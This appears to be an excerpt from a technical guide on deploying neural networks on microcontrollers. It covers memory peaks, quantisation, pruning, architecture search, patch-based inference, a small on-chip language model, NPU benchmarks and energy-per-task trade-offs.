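Peak memory use usually comes from one early layer, where the picture is still large. In *Peak-Memory Schedules You Can Trust*, Fomin, Koryabkin and Sheludko (2026) analysed 16 microcontroller-sized networks and found that the peak in every one was the input plus the output of a single layer. They also proved that no other order of the layers would lower it. Reordering did lower the peak by 10% in a larger network with parallel branches. They analysed the networks' structure without running them on microcontrollers, but the result is a reason for designers to start with the largest layer.

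A network with fewer weights can therefore need more memory. Lin and colleagues found that MobileNetV2 was 4.2 times smaller than ResNet-50, an older network of about the same accuracy, but had a peak memory 2.3 times higher.

The formula leaves out the memory that the rest of the software uses. *Right In-Place (RiP) Convolution* (Busoye, Busoye and Eigbe, 2026) gives a full memory breakdown for an image classifier on a Raspberry Pi Pico, which has 262,144 bytes of usable SRAM. The activations took 247,808 bytes and would have fitted by themselves, but temporary buffers, system software and the stack (the memory for function calls) took another 28,548 bytes, which put the total 14,212 bytes over the limit.

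The total also depends on the chip and its software. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* reports that one model needed 232,412 bytes of working memory on the RP2040 and 304,972 on an ESP32-S3. Faster arithmetic routines can account for part of such a gap because they need their own buffers. A designer should therefore treat the calculated peak as a minimum and measure the actual peak on the chosen chip.

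Published comparisons need the same care. *TE-COMP* (Ngo, 2026) presents a compiler that turns a trained network into a self-contained C program, and reports that it uses on average 38% less SRAM than TinyEngine, an established engine for microcontrollers. For the smallest picture classifier in the comparison, it reports 45 KB against TinyEngine's 266 KB. But Busoye and colleagues measured TinyEngine's activations for the same classifier at 46,080 bytes (45 KB), so the 266 KB probably includes memory that the 45 KB reported for TE-COMP leaves out.

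### Store the numbers in fewer bits

Quantisation replaces each 32-bit number with a small integer. Abushahla, Varam and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers*, give the usual formulas, where b is the number of bits:

s = (x_max − x_min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

q = clamp(round(x / s) + z)

x ≈ s × (q − z)

The scale s is the distance between neighbouring steps, z is the integer that stands for zero, and q is the integer that the chip stores. Clamping moves any result outside the integer range to the nearest end of that range.

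Suppose a layer's activations lie between −0.5 and 2.05. At 8 bits the scale is 2.55 / 255 = 0.01, and the zero point z is 50. An activation of 0.304 becomes 30 + 50 = 80, which stands for 0.30, so the error is 0.004. At 4 bits the scale is 2.55 / 15 = 0.17 and z is 3. The same activation becomes 5, which stands for 0.34, and an activation of 0.08 is rounded to zero. The largest rounding error grows from 0.005 at 8 bits to 0.085 at 4 bits.

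Using numbers with fewer bits saves energy as well as memory. A multiply-accumulate operation (MAC) on 8-bit integers uses roughly a twentieth of the energy of one on 32-bit numbers, according to Abushahla and colleagues.

The range of the weights is known once training ends, but activations change with every input. Developers therefore run sample data through the network and record the range of each layer's activations, a step called calibration. If a single activation reaches 25, the 8-bit scale in the example rises from 0.01 to 0.1, and every ordinary activation is stored ten times more coarsely. To avoid this, many developers leave out the most extreme 1% or 0.1% of values when setting the range and let the chip clamp them. They also often give each channel of weights its own scale.

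Kızılateş (2026), in *From Compression to Deployment*, shows what happens without calibration. He built a network that recognises six activities, such as walking and standing, from an accelerometer at the waist. It runs on a chip with 16 KB of flash and 512 bytes of SRAM. He stored its numbers in a 16-bit format that covers only −1 to 1, but some activations reached 62. The network's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed and false detections, fell from 0.918 to 0.16, and it no longer recognised standing at all. He then recorded the largest value of each activation on some training data, added a 10% margin and gave each its own scale, which restored the score. (The 0.918 comes from one training run. The average over five was 0.853.)

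Developers can quantise a network after training or during it. Quantising afterwards takes minutes and needs only the calibration data. In quantisation-aware training, the program rounds the weights and activations on every forward pass, so the error that training reduces includes the effect of rounding. A slight change in a number usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the backward step would give no information about which way to adjust the weights. Training programs therefore calculate the backward step as if rounding had left the numbers unchanged.

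Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez (2026), in *Oído*, tried both methods on a speech recogniser with 13 million weights. They measured its word error rate on clear and on more difficult recordings of people reading books aloud. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken.

| Weights | Size | Errors, clear | Errors, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
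| 32 bits | 52 MB | 3.68% | 8.11% |
| 8 bits, after training | 14.0 MB | 3.70% | 8.23% |
| 4 bits, after training | | 14.1% | 22.0% |
| 4 bits, with further training | 8.3 MB | 4.61% | 9.98% |

The 4-bit model is more than half the size of the 8-bit one because some of its layers stay at 8 bits. This evidence suggests that quantizing to 8 bits after training is a sensible default, and that quantizing to 4 bits calls for retraining. Performance can fall more on rare cases than the average score shows, so rare cases need a separate test.

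### Remove weights or train a smaller network

Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least. It can remove single weights or whole channels, but only removing channels lowers peak memory.

Setting half of the quarter-width MobileNet's 208,000 weights to zero leaves 104 KB of weights at 8 bits. Recording where they belong takes one bit for each original position, which adds 26 KB, for a total of 130 KB instead of 208. This does not shrink the activations. Cutting the output of the pointwise layer with the largest activations from 16 channels to 12 reduces its combined input and output from 55,296 bytes to 46,080. The first layer also needs 46,080 bytes, so cutting more channels from the pointwise layer would not lower the peak further.

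Another method, low-rank factorisation, replaces an m by n matrix of weights with two thin matrices, m by r and r by n, with r × (m + n) weights in total. For a 16 by 16 matrix, r = 4 halves the 256 weights, while r = 8 saves nothing. Kızılateş chose r = 8 for his largest matrix because it worked best, so his saving there came from pruning half of the weights in the thin matrices. The whole network shrank from 440 numbers to 283, or 566 bytes at two bytes each, not counting the positions of the remaining weights. He also used 2 KB of flash, over three times as much as the weights take up, to store tables of precomputed results for two slow functions. The tables made the chip run 30 times faster, because it has no circuit for multiplication and had been calculating those functions step by step.

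In distillation, a small network (the student) learns from a large one (the teacher). The training error combines two parts:

error = (1 − a) × mismatch with the correct label + a × mismatch with the teacher's output

where a is between 0 and 1. For one window of movement the teacher might output 70% walking, 28% climbing stairs and 2% sitting. The student then learns that the window resembles climbing stairs, which the label "walking" does not include.

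Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez had mixed results with knowledge distillation. They wanted to cut the first layers of their speech recogniser from 176 channels to 64, but plain pruning broke the model. They succeeded by training the small layers to reproduce the output of the large ones and then training the whole network further. In another stage, they trained the recogniser on short pieces of speech to match its own output for the full recording, but dropped the method after the error rate stayed at 14 to 15% for 20,000 training steps.

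Boosted decision trees work well on tables of sensor readings and may be a better choice than a neural network. The model consists of many small trees of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the temperature is above 20 degrees, and the program adds up their results. Herrmann, Stenkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Boosted Trees on a Diet*, made these models smaller by adding a penalty during training whenever a tree used a new sensor reading or threshold. The trees then reused the same few thresholds, so the device could store each one once. Their models were 4 to 16 times smaller than those of LightGBM, a standard program for training such trees, with the same performance.

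### Search for a network that fits

Architecture search automates the choice of layers, widths and input size. A program tries many designs and looks for

the highest accuracy, with peak memory ≤ φ_R, flash ≤ φ_F and MACs ≤ φ_M

which is the form used in *Running hardware-aware neural architecture search on embedded devices under 512MB of RAM* (2026). The limits φ come from the chip and the time budget.

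Memory limits quickly rule out designs because activations grow with the number of channels and with the square of the image's side length. Increasing the side from 96 to 128 pixels raises the quarter-width MobileNet's peak activation memory from 55,296 bytes to 98,304, nearly all the working memory of a C3 chip. Keeping 96 pixels and doubling the width raises it to 110,592 bytes, which is too much for the chip.

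MCUNet, which Ji Lin and colleagues presented in 2020, made this approach well known. Its search first chose a range of picture sizes and network widths to suit the chip's memory, then looked for the best network within that range. The team designed TinyEngine, the software that runs the network, alongside the search. Lin and colleagues reported in a 2023 review that MCUNet correctly classified 68.0% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, using 416 KB of working memory and 1.7 MB of flash. A half-width MobileNetV1 with an earlier software library had reached 59.5%. The engine mattered as much as the network. On one chip, a small MCUNet model that detects people took 587 milliseconds and 163 KB with TensorFlow Lite Micro, and 27 milliseconds and 59 KB with TinyEngine.

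Recent work reduces the computation needed for the search. An older method, NanoNAS, measures each candidate's memory use only after training it, and its search phase takes 60 to 76% of the total running time. *ENAS* (2026) calculates memory use before training and discards candidates that do not fit. *MCUFlowNet* (2026), which estimates motion between camera frames, removes the memory limit from the search by restructuring the network. The new structure lowers peak memory by 18% and places the peak in a layer that the search does not change, so none of the 23,328 designs in the search can exceed it.

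### Compute the picture in patches

Since one large early layer sets the peak memory use, a designer can also split that layer's work. MCUNetV2, from 2021, runs the first few layers on one patch of the picture at a time and keeps only the small output of the last of these layers. Lin and colleagues used it to raise the picture size from 160 to 224 pixels and ImageNet accuracy to 71.8%, with 434 KB of memory. Processing a picture took 859 milliseconds instead of 463.

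The extra time comes partly from the larger picture and partly from overlaps. A 3 by 3 filter at the edge of a patch uses values from the neighbouring patch, so the chip calculates values near the borders more than once. The quarter-width MobileNet does about 7.5 million MACs per picture, and its first four layers reduce the picture to a 24 by 24 grid. Running those layers in four patches cuts peak memory by a third, to 36,864 bytes, the amount a later layer needs. The overlaps add about 1% to the network's MACs. Running the first eight layers in patches, down to a 12 by 12 grid, cuts the peak to about 25 KB, but the overlaps add 7%. The overlaps add more MACs as more layers run in patches and as the patches get smaller.

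These savings require the chip to read the picture from the camera piece by piece. If the whole picture stays in SRAM, it takes 27,648 bytes throughout, and peak memory use is still about 52 KB with either scheme. A designer can also keep the overlapping numbers instead of recalculating them, but *msf-CNN* (2025) explains that this uses some of the memory that the patches save.

Busoye and colleagues found a way to save memory without repeating any arithmetic. As a layer works through the picture row by row, it no longer needs the first rows of its input, so it can write its output over them. Their method puts the input at the end of the buffer and writes the output from the beginning. A formula gives the smallest gap between them that keeps the output from overwriting input the layer has yet to read. By this formula, MobileNet's largest layer needs 36,864 bytes, the size of its output alone.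 The whole network would then need less than 40 KB for activations and might run on a C2 chip, if the rest of the software fits in about 10 KB.

On eleven MCUNet models, the method cut peak memory by 12.5 to 33.3% compared with a version of TinyEngine that already overwrote the inputs of depthwise layers, without changing the speed or the outputs. Nine of the eleven models fitted on a Raspberry Pi Pico, up from six. The method can't overwrite an input that a later layer still needs, which limits it in networks with many connections that skip layers.

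### Check how fast the chip can read the weights

A model can fit on a device and still be too slow because the chip can't read its weights fast enough. In October 2026, Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez published read speeds for the $5.19 ESP32-S3 module that runs Oído, their English speech recogniser. They measured 3,800 MB per second for the module's 512 KB of SRAM, 89 MB per second for its 8 MB of external RAM and 32 MB per second for its 16 MB of flash.

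In streaming mode, where text appears while the person is still talking, the recogniser has to read every weight again for each new piece of sound. This sets a lower limit on the computing time per second of speech:

limit = (bytes in external RAM / 89 MB/s + bytes in flash / 32 MB/s) / length of the piece

The first version had 14 MB of weights, of which 5 MB fitted in external RAM. Reading those 5 MB at 89 MB/s and the other 9 MB at 32 MB/s took 0.34 seconds. The chip had to read all the weights for each 0.64-second piece of speech, so it spent at least 0.53 seconds per second of speech on reading, not counting arithmetic.

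The recogniser actually took between 1.77 and 1.96 seconds to process each second of speech, so it fell further behind the longer someone spoke. Reading the weights accounts for less than a third of that time, and the redesign reduced the arithmetic too. Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez joined pairs of sound frames so that most layers ran half as often, used the lighter first layers, and stored most weights in 4 bits so that more of them fitted in external RAM. They also had the chip fetch the next 16 KB of weights while it was still multiplying the current ones, which sped up the layers by 38 to 41%. With untrained weights, the 4-bit format alone lowered the computing time from 1.46 to 1.32 seconds per second of speech, and the lighter first layers alone lowered it to 1.14. All the changes to the network together lowered it to 0.46.

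The table compares the finished recognisers. Each also uses a small language model that helps choose between similar-sounding words.

| Version | Computing per second of speech | Wait for the final text | Errors, clear / difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, streaming | 1.96 s | 4.1 to 11.1 s | 4.9% / 11.0% |
| Second, 16 blocks of layers | 0.72 s | 0.43 s | 7.1% / 16.4% |
| Second, 12 blocks of layers | 0.54 s | 0.26 s | 9.8% / 21.0% |

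The device also waits 0.8 seconds to be sure that the speaker has finished. Part of the loss in accuracy comes from using audio pieces of 0.64 seconds instead of 1.28. With 1.28-second pieces, the larger new model has error rates of 6.0% and 14.0%. The speed figures come from one board and the error rates from a PC that runs the same arithmetic. The board and the PC produced the same text for all 18 recordings compared. The tests with background noise were not repeated on the second version.

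Better hardware can run larger models. *Streaming Speech Recognition on a Microcontroller* (2026) describes a recogniser with 65.7 million weights stored in 2 and 4 bits, about five times as many weights as Oído has. It runs on an ESP32-P4 with two 400 MHz cores and takes 0.59 seconds to process each second of speech. Its error rates were 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points lower than those of Oído's first streaming version.

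Even the larger of the new Oído models gets about one word in 14 wrong on clear recordings and one in six on difficult ones. That is accurate enough for notes that the speaker can correct, but a device that unlocks a door or starts a machine on a spoken command should ask for confirmation.

### A story model on a microcontroller

Language models are much harder to fit. They produce text one token (a word or part of one) at a time and use all their weights for each token. In November 2026 Ngo used the TE-COMP compiler to put a model trained on short children's stories on a $25 chip made for cars. The chip has a Cortex-M7 processor at 160 MHz, 512 KB of SRAM and 4 MB of flash. The complete program uses 249 KB of SRAM and 3.62 MB of flash, and takes about 1.15 seconds to produce each token.

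The original model has 8.3 million weights. Ngo stored each weight in 4 bits, plus a 16-bit scale shared by each block of 32 weights, for an average of 4.5 bits per weight. At that size, all 8.3 million would need 4.7 MB, more than the chip's flash. Most of the weights are in the vocabulary table, which has 128 weights for each of 50,257 tokens. Ngo kept only 14,632 of the tokens, which removed about 4.6 million weights and left about 3.7 million on the chip.

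SRAM limits how much text the model can take into account. The model stores two lists of 128 numbers for every earlier token in each of its eight layers. That is 2,048 numbers per token, or 1 KB at 4 bits each. The 96 tokens that Ngo allows need 98 KB, plus about 10 KB for scales, and 500 tokens would fill the SRAM.

Ngo's work shows that a language model can run on such a chip and that a compiler can generate the program. The evaluation covers memory and speed, but not the quality of the text. The model learned from children's stories and was not trained to follow instructions or answer questions about the world. A 200-token story takes almost four minutes to generate and is twice as long as the text the model can take into account. At 0.1 to 0.3 watts, a common range for microcontrollers, each token uses 0.1 to 0.35 joules, so the wristband's entire battery would be enough for roughly 8,000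 to 23,000 tokens. On this evidence, a language model on a microcontroller can produce short, simple text for entertainment, but designers have no grounds to let it make decisions.

### Recognise a model that does not fit

The easiest failure to notice is an allocation error, which occurs when the software requests more memory than is available. It may appear during the build, as with the model that overflowed the RP2040's flash, or only when the device starts. *Streaming Speech Recognition on a Microcontroller* describes a build that had 40 KB of internal memory free but failed at start-up because the operating system had to reserve a block for data transfers. The release build has 121 KB free. Developers should therefore test with the radio, the display and all other software switched on.

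Silent corruption is more dangerous because the device keeps giving answers. Busoye and colleagues found an example in a formula for overwriting inputs that Gural and Murmann published in 2019. The formula made the buffer one or two numbers too small for every convolutional layer of the network in that paper, so the output overwrote input that the layer still needed. The writes stayed inside the buffer, and the chip raised no error. For a layer that goes from 16 channels to 64, the shortfall would be 32 numbers.

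The cause of a failure can also lie outside the calculation. When Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez ran Oído on both cores of the chip at 240 MHz, it produced wrong text, and it crashed in about one run in eight. The same program worked in an emulator, and on the board with both cores at 160 MHz. They located the errors by comparing checksums of every layer's output with the emulator's, but they never found the cause. They switched the second core off.

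Any developer can run the same test by giving a PC and the device identical inputs, with the device at its final clock speed, and comparing the checksums of each layer. If the two use slightly different arithmetic, the developer has to set a tolerance and compare the final answers on many inputs. Ngo found and fixed five numerical errors in model conversion this way, but then compared final answers on only ten pictures per model, probably too few to reveal an accuracy loss of a few percentage points.

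Some programs fit in memory at first but run out after hours or days. A program may fail to release memory after each run, or leave free memory in pieces too small to use. Reserving one fixed block for all activations at start-up, as TensorFlow Lite Micro does, avoids both problems inside the model, but they can still occur in the rest of the program. Memory use can also grow with the input. In Oído's mode for complete utterances, working memory grew from 1.9 MB for 15 seconds of speech to 2.4 MB for 20 seconds, the longest input it accepts. A recogniser that takes 1.96 seconds to process each second of speech falls behind by about half a second every second, and would fill an eight-second sound buffer in about 16 seconds. Developers should test the device with the longest input it accepts, run it for several days, and log the lowest amount of free memory.

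A failed run can also leave the previous answer in the output buffer. If the program does not check for failure, a fall detector may report an hour-old "no fall" as new. The program should clear the buffer before each run and mark each answer with the time of its input. If no new answer arrives in time, the device should switch to its fallback.

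## Choose a processor and measure what it delivers

A model that fits in memory must also finish before the deadline and within the energy budget. Running time and energy use both depend on the processor, and advertised speeds are a poor guide to either. In one independent comparison, a chip advertised at 30 billion operations a second took twice as long to run a network as a chip advertised at 4.8 billion. A designer can estimate running time on paper to rule out clearly unsuitable chips, but should choose one only after measuring the real model on it.

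### Estimate the running time

The simplest estimate divides the model's arithmetic by the chip's speed:

time = MACs per run / MACs per second

The speed estimate should come from a similar network measured on the same chip. Zhang and colleagues (presented in 2022, online August 2026) ran three keyword recognisers of one family on a 64 MHz Arduino board. The smallest does 8.3 million MACs and took 646 milliseconds, or about 13 million MACs a second. At that speed, the largest, with 65.7 million MACs, should take 5.1 seconds, but it took 3.8, so the estimate was a third too high. At these speeds, a wristband with the same chip could run a network of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 million MACs in its 50 milliseconds.

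Estimates based on a chip's theoretical peak speed, by contrast, are too optimistic, because real code spends time fetching and rearranging data. On the Arduino board, a network that detects people reached only 70% of the peak. Zhang and colleagues made much more accurate predictions from the number of instructions each layer needs and the time each instruction takes. Their predictions for five whole networks were off by at most 5.1%.

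A neural processing unit (NPU), a circuit that does many MACs at once, adds more terms:

time = start-up + bytes moved / transfer speed + MACs on the NPU / NPU speed + MACs left over / processor speed + final steps

Start-up covers switching on the NPU and setting it up. The second term covers loading weights and inputs and fetching results, the same kind of delay that slowed Oído. The "MACs left over" belong to operations that the NPU does not support, so the main processor runs them. An advertised speed covers only the third term, and is usually calculated with every MAC circuit busy and the clock at its maximum. Makers also quote speeds in operations instead of MACs, and many count one MAC as two operations.

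### Choose among four kinds of processor

The cheapest option, at a few dollars, is a plain microcontroller, typically with one of Arm's Cortex-M cores. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) explains that these chips have no circuits for multiplying whole matrices, so the processor works through each layer in sequence. Software greatly affects their speed and energy use. When Zhang and colleagues ran their small speech model as ordinary C code on an 80 MHz chip, each run took 488 milliseconds and used 54.2 millijoules. With CMSIS-NN, Arm's library of neural network routines, the same model on the same chip took 46 milliseconds and used 5.1 millijoules. The library saves time and energy by using instructions that do two MACs at a time and by fetching data from memory less often.

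The operating system can waste some of that gain. Adding one barely changed the running time but raised the energy to 8.4 millijoules, mostly because it switched on parts of the chip that the model did not need. Removing support for those parts cut the energy to 5.6 millijoules. A designer should try both changes before paying for a faster chip.

The next option is a microcontroller with wider vector instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. The ESP32-S3, the chip on the $5.19 module that runs Oído, handles 128 bits at a time, enough for sixteen 8-bit numbers. The gain depends on whether the software uses these instructions for the model's layers.

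A microcontroller with an NPU has a grid of MAC circuits, usually with memory beside each one to shorten the distance weights travel. Most of these NPUs need 8-bit numbers and support only some kinds of layer. According to its data sheet, the STM32N6 from STMicroelectronics, a current example, has an 800 MHz Cortex-M55 core next to the NPU and 4.2 MB of SRAM, and draws 263 microwatts asleep. Its SRAM is about four times the upper end of Bormann's largest microcontroller class. Ambiq's Apollo4 Plus, a low-power chip without an NPU, has a 192 MHz core and 2.75 MB of SRAM and draws 51 microwatts asleep, according to Ambiq. *Is Low Power Enough?* (Lee, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) gives these specifications and also reports measurements of both chips at work.

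The last option is a small computer that runs Linux, such as a Raspberry Pi. It can run almost any model or software, but Lee and colleagues note that such boards draw hundreds of milliwatts even when idle. A 300-milliwatt draw would empty the wristband's 2,660-joule cell in about two and a half hours. A Linux board therefore suits a device with mains power, a solar panel or a large battery.

These four options are only roughly in order of power draw. In the benchmark below, two chips with NPUs drew far less power than the ESP32-S3 while running the same networks.

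### Work one network from the advertised speed to the measured energy

In *Benchmarking Ultra-Low-Power µNPUs*, Millar, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared seven platforms: four microcontrollers with NPUs, a small Linux board with an NPU, and two microcontrollers without one. They ran five networks, which classified pictures, detected people or reconstructed machine vibration signals. All five used 8-bit numbers and only operations that every NPU supports. The main processors ran at 100 MHz, except the one on the Linux board, whose times the team rescaled. They timed start-up, data movement, the network's arithmetic and the final steps separately, and measured the power each stage used.

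One of the networks, ResidualNet, sorts small colour pictures into 100 categories. The paper lists it at 37.8 million MACs and 18.5 million floating-point operations, but a MAC is two operations, so the two headings are probably swapped. If so, dividing 37.8 million by each chip's advertised operations per second shows that the network should take 1.3 milliseconds on the MAX78000 from Analog Devices (30 billion) and 7.9 milliseconds on the MCXN947 from NXP (4.8 billion).

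| Chip | Advertised operations per second | Estimated time | Measured time | Measured energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX78000 (NPU) | 30 billion | 1.3 ms | 29.6 ms | 0.81 mJ |
| MCXN947 (NPU) | 4.8 billion | 7.9 ms | 14.2 ms | 0.51 mJ |
| GAP8 (NPU) | 22.65 billion | 1.7 ms | 51.1 ms | 5.9 mJ |
| Himax WE2 (NPU) | 512 billion | 0.07 ms | 11.1 ms | 1.2 mJ |
| STM32H7A3 (no NPU) | none | | 282 ms | 15.5 mJ |
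| ESP32-S3 (vector instructions) | none | | about 385 ms | about 53 mJ |

Each measured time is the sum of four stages, and each energy figure is the sum of every stage's time multiplied by its power. On the MAX78000, start-up took 0.07 milliseconds, moving data 26.53, the arithmetic 2.89 and the final steps 0.12. Moving data therefore took 90% of the time and 83% of the energy. The NXP chip took 13 milliseconds for the arithmetic but less than one to move the data, so it finished in half the time and used less energy. A device that keeps its weights loaded in the MAX78000's NPU between runs avoids some of the data movement, but it has to keep that memory powered.

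The 100 MHz setting explains some of the gap between the estimates and the measurements, because several of these chips can run faster. It can't explain the 150-fold gap on the Himax chip. The advertised speeds also ranked the chips in the wrong order. The GAP8's advertised speed was close to the MAX78000's, but in the measurements the GAP8 was by far the slowest of the four NPU chips.

All four used much less energy than the STM32H7A3, though the advantage was smaller on a smaller network. The STM32H7A3 used 0.29 millijoules to run the vibration network, which needs about a seventieth of ResidualNet's arithmetic. That is hardly more than the 0.26 millijoules the MAX78000 used. The NXP chip used only 0.027 millijoules, so a designer with a small model should compare particular chips before ruling out an NPU.

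The Linux board, a Milk-V Duo, computed every network in under a millisecond. It used about 0.11 millijoules to run ResidualNet, the least of any platform, but around 100 millijoules with start-up included. It would need to run the network roughly 140 times per start-up to use less energy per picture than the MAX78000, not counting the power it draws between pictures.

Millar and colleagues avoided unsupported operations, so they did not measure the effect of these operations, but real networks often contain some. The MAX78000, for example, supports only 1 by 1 and 3 by 3 image filters. If 5% of ResidualNet's arithmetic moved from NXP's NPU to a main processor as fast as the STM32H7A3, that 5% would take 14 milliseconds. The other 95% takes slightly less than that on the NPU, so the total time would nearly double. Before choosing a chip, a designer should run the maker's conversion tool on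 the model and check its list of operations left to the main processor.

The benchmark sampled power only 50 times a second, so its power figures for stages shorter than a millisecond are less certain than the totals. It also did not measure accuracy, and all five networks it tested are convolutional.

### Check whether the network is large enough for an NPU

*Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (Fanariotis, Orphanoudakis and Fotopoulos, 2025) measures networks running on one chip with and without its NPU, to isolate the NPU's effect. The chip, an Alif Ensemble E7, has a Cortex-M55 core and an Ethos-U55, the same NPU design as in the Himax chip. A pin on the chip signalled the start and end of each run to the meter. The team subtracted the energy the chip would have used while idle, so the figures include only the energy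 each run adds.

| Network | Time without NPU | Time with NPU | Energy without NPU | Energy with NPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 3.2 ms | 5.2 ms | 0.14 mJ | 0.21 mJ |
| MiniResNet | 47 ms | 5.1 ms | 2.6 mJ | 0.21 mJ |
| FD-MobileNet | 74 ms | 10.7 ms | 4.5 mJ | 0.50 mJ |
| MobileNetV2 | 320 ms | 8 ms | 21 mJ | 0.40 mJ |
| TinyYolo (finds objects) | 10,589 ms | 84 ms | 690 mJ | 5.0 mJ |

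With the NPU, the smallest network ran slower and used about 50% more energy than without it, while the largest used well under a hundredth as much. The NPU was busy for only 5% of its cycles on the digit network. Fanariotis and colleagues attribute this to the fixed overhead of handing work to the NPU, but their cycle counts suggest that part of that overhead may be avoidable. The digit network and MiniResNet each took almost exactly 739,000 NPU cycles, although the NPU was busy for ten times as many of those cycles with MiniResNet. FD-MobileNet took almost exactly twice as many cycles in total. This pattern would appear if the software checked for a finished result only at fixed intervals. A designer who sees the same running time for very different networks should look for this kind of wait.

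A sixth network, SSD-MobileNet, could not run on the main processor because the software there lacked one operation. With the NPU, it took 10.7 milliseconds. Support for operations can therefore favor either the main processor or the NPU.

Start-up time adds up when a network runs in many small pieces. Laroche and Miccini (2026), in *Does per-frame early exit pay?*, built networks that remove noise from speech, for products such as hearing aids, and ran them on the STM32N6. Each run handles 16 milliseconds of sound. The smallest network took 0.64 milliseconds per run to do about 92,000 MACs, or only 143 million MACs a second on an NPU clocked at 1 GHz. Deeper networks needed more NPU launches, while wider ones gave the MAC circuits more to do at once. One network with 21% more MACs than another therefore ran 15% faster. Across ten networks, the time per MAC varied by a factor of 1.7.

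Rankings from one chip may not hold on another. In *Measure the Deployment, Not Just the Model*, Zales, Sharma and Srivastava (2026) measured six sound classifiers on two boards. The newer board cut the energy use of five by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9, but the sixth used 43% more energy there and fell from third to last. The researchers also chose 16 motion-tracking networks by operation count, and only nine fitted on the smallest of three test boards.

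### Test the whole job

Tests that measure a single run of a network leave out much of what a device does. *Ultra-Compact CNN Architectures for Tropical Bird Audio Detection on Microcontrollers* (2026) describes a bird detector that first turns each three seconds of sound into a picture of its frequencies. On a 480 MHz microcontroller, that step took 32 milliseconds and the network took 21, so a test of the network alone would have left out 60% of the computing time.

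MLPerf Tiny, the main standard benchmark for these devices, used to have this gap. MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs it, introduced it in 2021 with four tasks: recognising keywords, detecting a person in a picture, classifying small pictures and detecting faulty machine sounds. Person detection uses the quarter-width MobileNet. Entrants whose systems reach a task's minimum quality, such as 80% correct for person detection, report the time for one run and, optionally, the energy. In the closed division, every entrant runs an equivalent of the same model, so the results compare hardware and software. The open division allows other models.

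MLCommons lists four limitations of these tests. They did not include continuous input, where earlier sound affects the next answer. A separate computer prepared the input features. The energy figures did not reflect a device that sleeps between runs, and the rules were unclear about the time needed to load data.

Version 1.3 added a streaming test to fill these gaps. An interface board plays the device a 20-minute recording with music, speech and traffic noise, in which the word "Marvin" occurs 50 times. The board logs when the device signals a detection, which counts only if it comes within one second of the end of the word. A second signal shows when the processor is working, which gives the duty cycle, and a power monitor measures the energy used throughout. A chip does well only if it also goes to sleep quickly and draws little power while asleep.

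MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* allows up to eight missed words in 50 and eight false alarms in 20 minutes. Those limits ensure that entrants compare chips on a working model, but they permit a 16% miss rate and 24 false alarms an hour, far more than most people would accept at home.

The latest round is still version 1.3, which MLCommons (2025) published on 17 September 2025 with 70 results from four entrants, 27 of them with power measurements. The sample is small and entrants choose what to submit, so a chip that is missing may still perform well. Syntiant (2025), which makes chips for constant listening, reported that its NDP120 used the least energy in the streaming test and was busy about 2% of the time at 50 MHz. Somvanshi and colleagues estimate that the same chip uses about 35 microjoules per keyword run.

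Manufacturers' summaries need checking against the official table. STMicroelectronics' *Latest MLPerf Tiny benchmark results* (2025) reports more than 48 keyword-spotting runs a second on an STM32U3, a low-power chip with no NPU. That is more than fast enough for listening to commands. It also gives the power as 245 milliwatts, or about 5 millijoules per run, which seems high for a chip it describes as ultra-low-power and may be a mistake in the units.

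### Decide whether a faster chip saves energy

A faster chip usually draws more power but can sleep sooner. For a job that repeats every T seconds, the energy per period is

E = E_wake + E_run + P_sleep × (T − t)

where t is the time awake, E_wake the cost of waking and E_run the cost of the work. The faster chip wins if it saves more on the work than it adds in waking and sleeping.

Lee and colleagues ran the same image classifier on the STM32N6 and the Apollo4 Plus. The STM32N6 drew more power (515 milliwatts against 12.5) but used less energy (7.1 millijoules against 51.7), because it finished in 13.8 milliseconds instead of 4.15 seconds. The comparison is biased toward the Apollo4 Plus, since its energy figure covers only the processor, while the STM32N6's covers the whole board.

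They also measured a complete wildlife-camera task: taking a picture, storing it on a memory card, finding the animal and sending a cropped picture by radio. The STM32N6 used 1.07 joules and the Apollo4 Plus used 5.52. Almost 90% of the difference came from writing to the memory card, which kept the Apollo4 Plus busy for five seconds. Without the card, the Apollo4 Plus would use about one and a half times as much energy as the STM32N6, rather than about five times as much.

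The STM32N6 draws more power asleep, so it pays off only if the device works often enough:

break-even jobs per day = 86,400 × extra sleep power / energy saved per job

For the camera, the break-even is four pictures a day. At one picture a day, the faster chip would use 2.4 times as much energy as the slower one. In a device that only classifies pictures, the faster chip saves 45 millijoules per job, and the break-even rises to about 410 pictures a day, or one every three and a half minutes. These figures use the makers' sleep power for the chips alone. If leakage from the rest of the STM32N6 board brought the board's sleep power to 1 milliwatt, the camera's break-even would rise to 18 pictures a day.

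Zales and colleagues showed how high waiting power can cancel the energy saved by a faster clock. They ran a motion-tracking network on the main processor of an STM32N6 development board at two clock speeds. A run took 6.7 milliseconds and 8.0 millijoules at 800 MHz, and 17.7 milliseconds and 17.1 millijoules at 300 MHz. But the board, which includes a debugging circuit, drew about 800 milliwatts while it waited. The faster run left 11 milliseconds of extra waiting, which used 8.8 millijoules, or 97% of the saving. Over a full period of 100 or 500 milliseconds, the slower clock used slightly less energy. If the board had slept at the power given in the chip's data sheet, the extra waiting would have used about 0.003 millijoules, and the faster clock would have used much less energy overall. A designer should therefore measure sleep power on the finished board, not on a development kit.

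A faster processor of the same kind does not save energy either. Of the three plain microcontrollers whose power Zhang and colleagues could measure, the 216 MHz one finished first but used the most energy, and the 64 MHz one did the most work per watt.

Heat can be another reason to run a processor slowly. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025) describes an ear-worn device that keeps its ESP32-S3 at 80 MHz while it listens for a wake word, to reduce power and heat. Each check for the word takes about 370 milliseconds, which is acceptable because the word lasts about a second.

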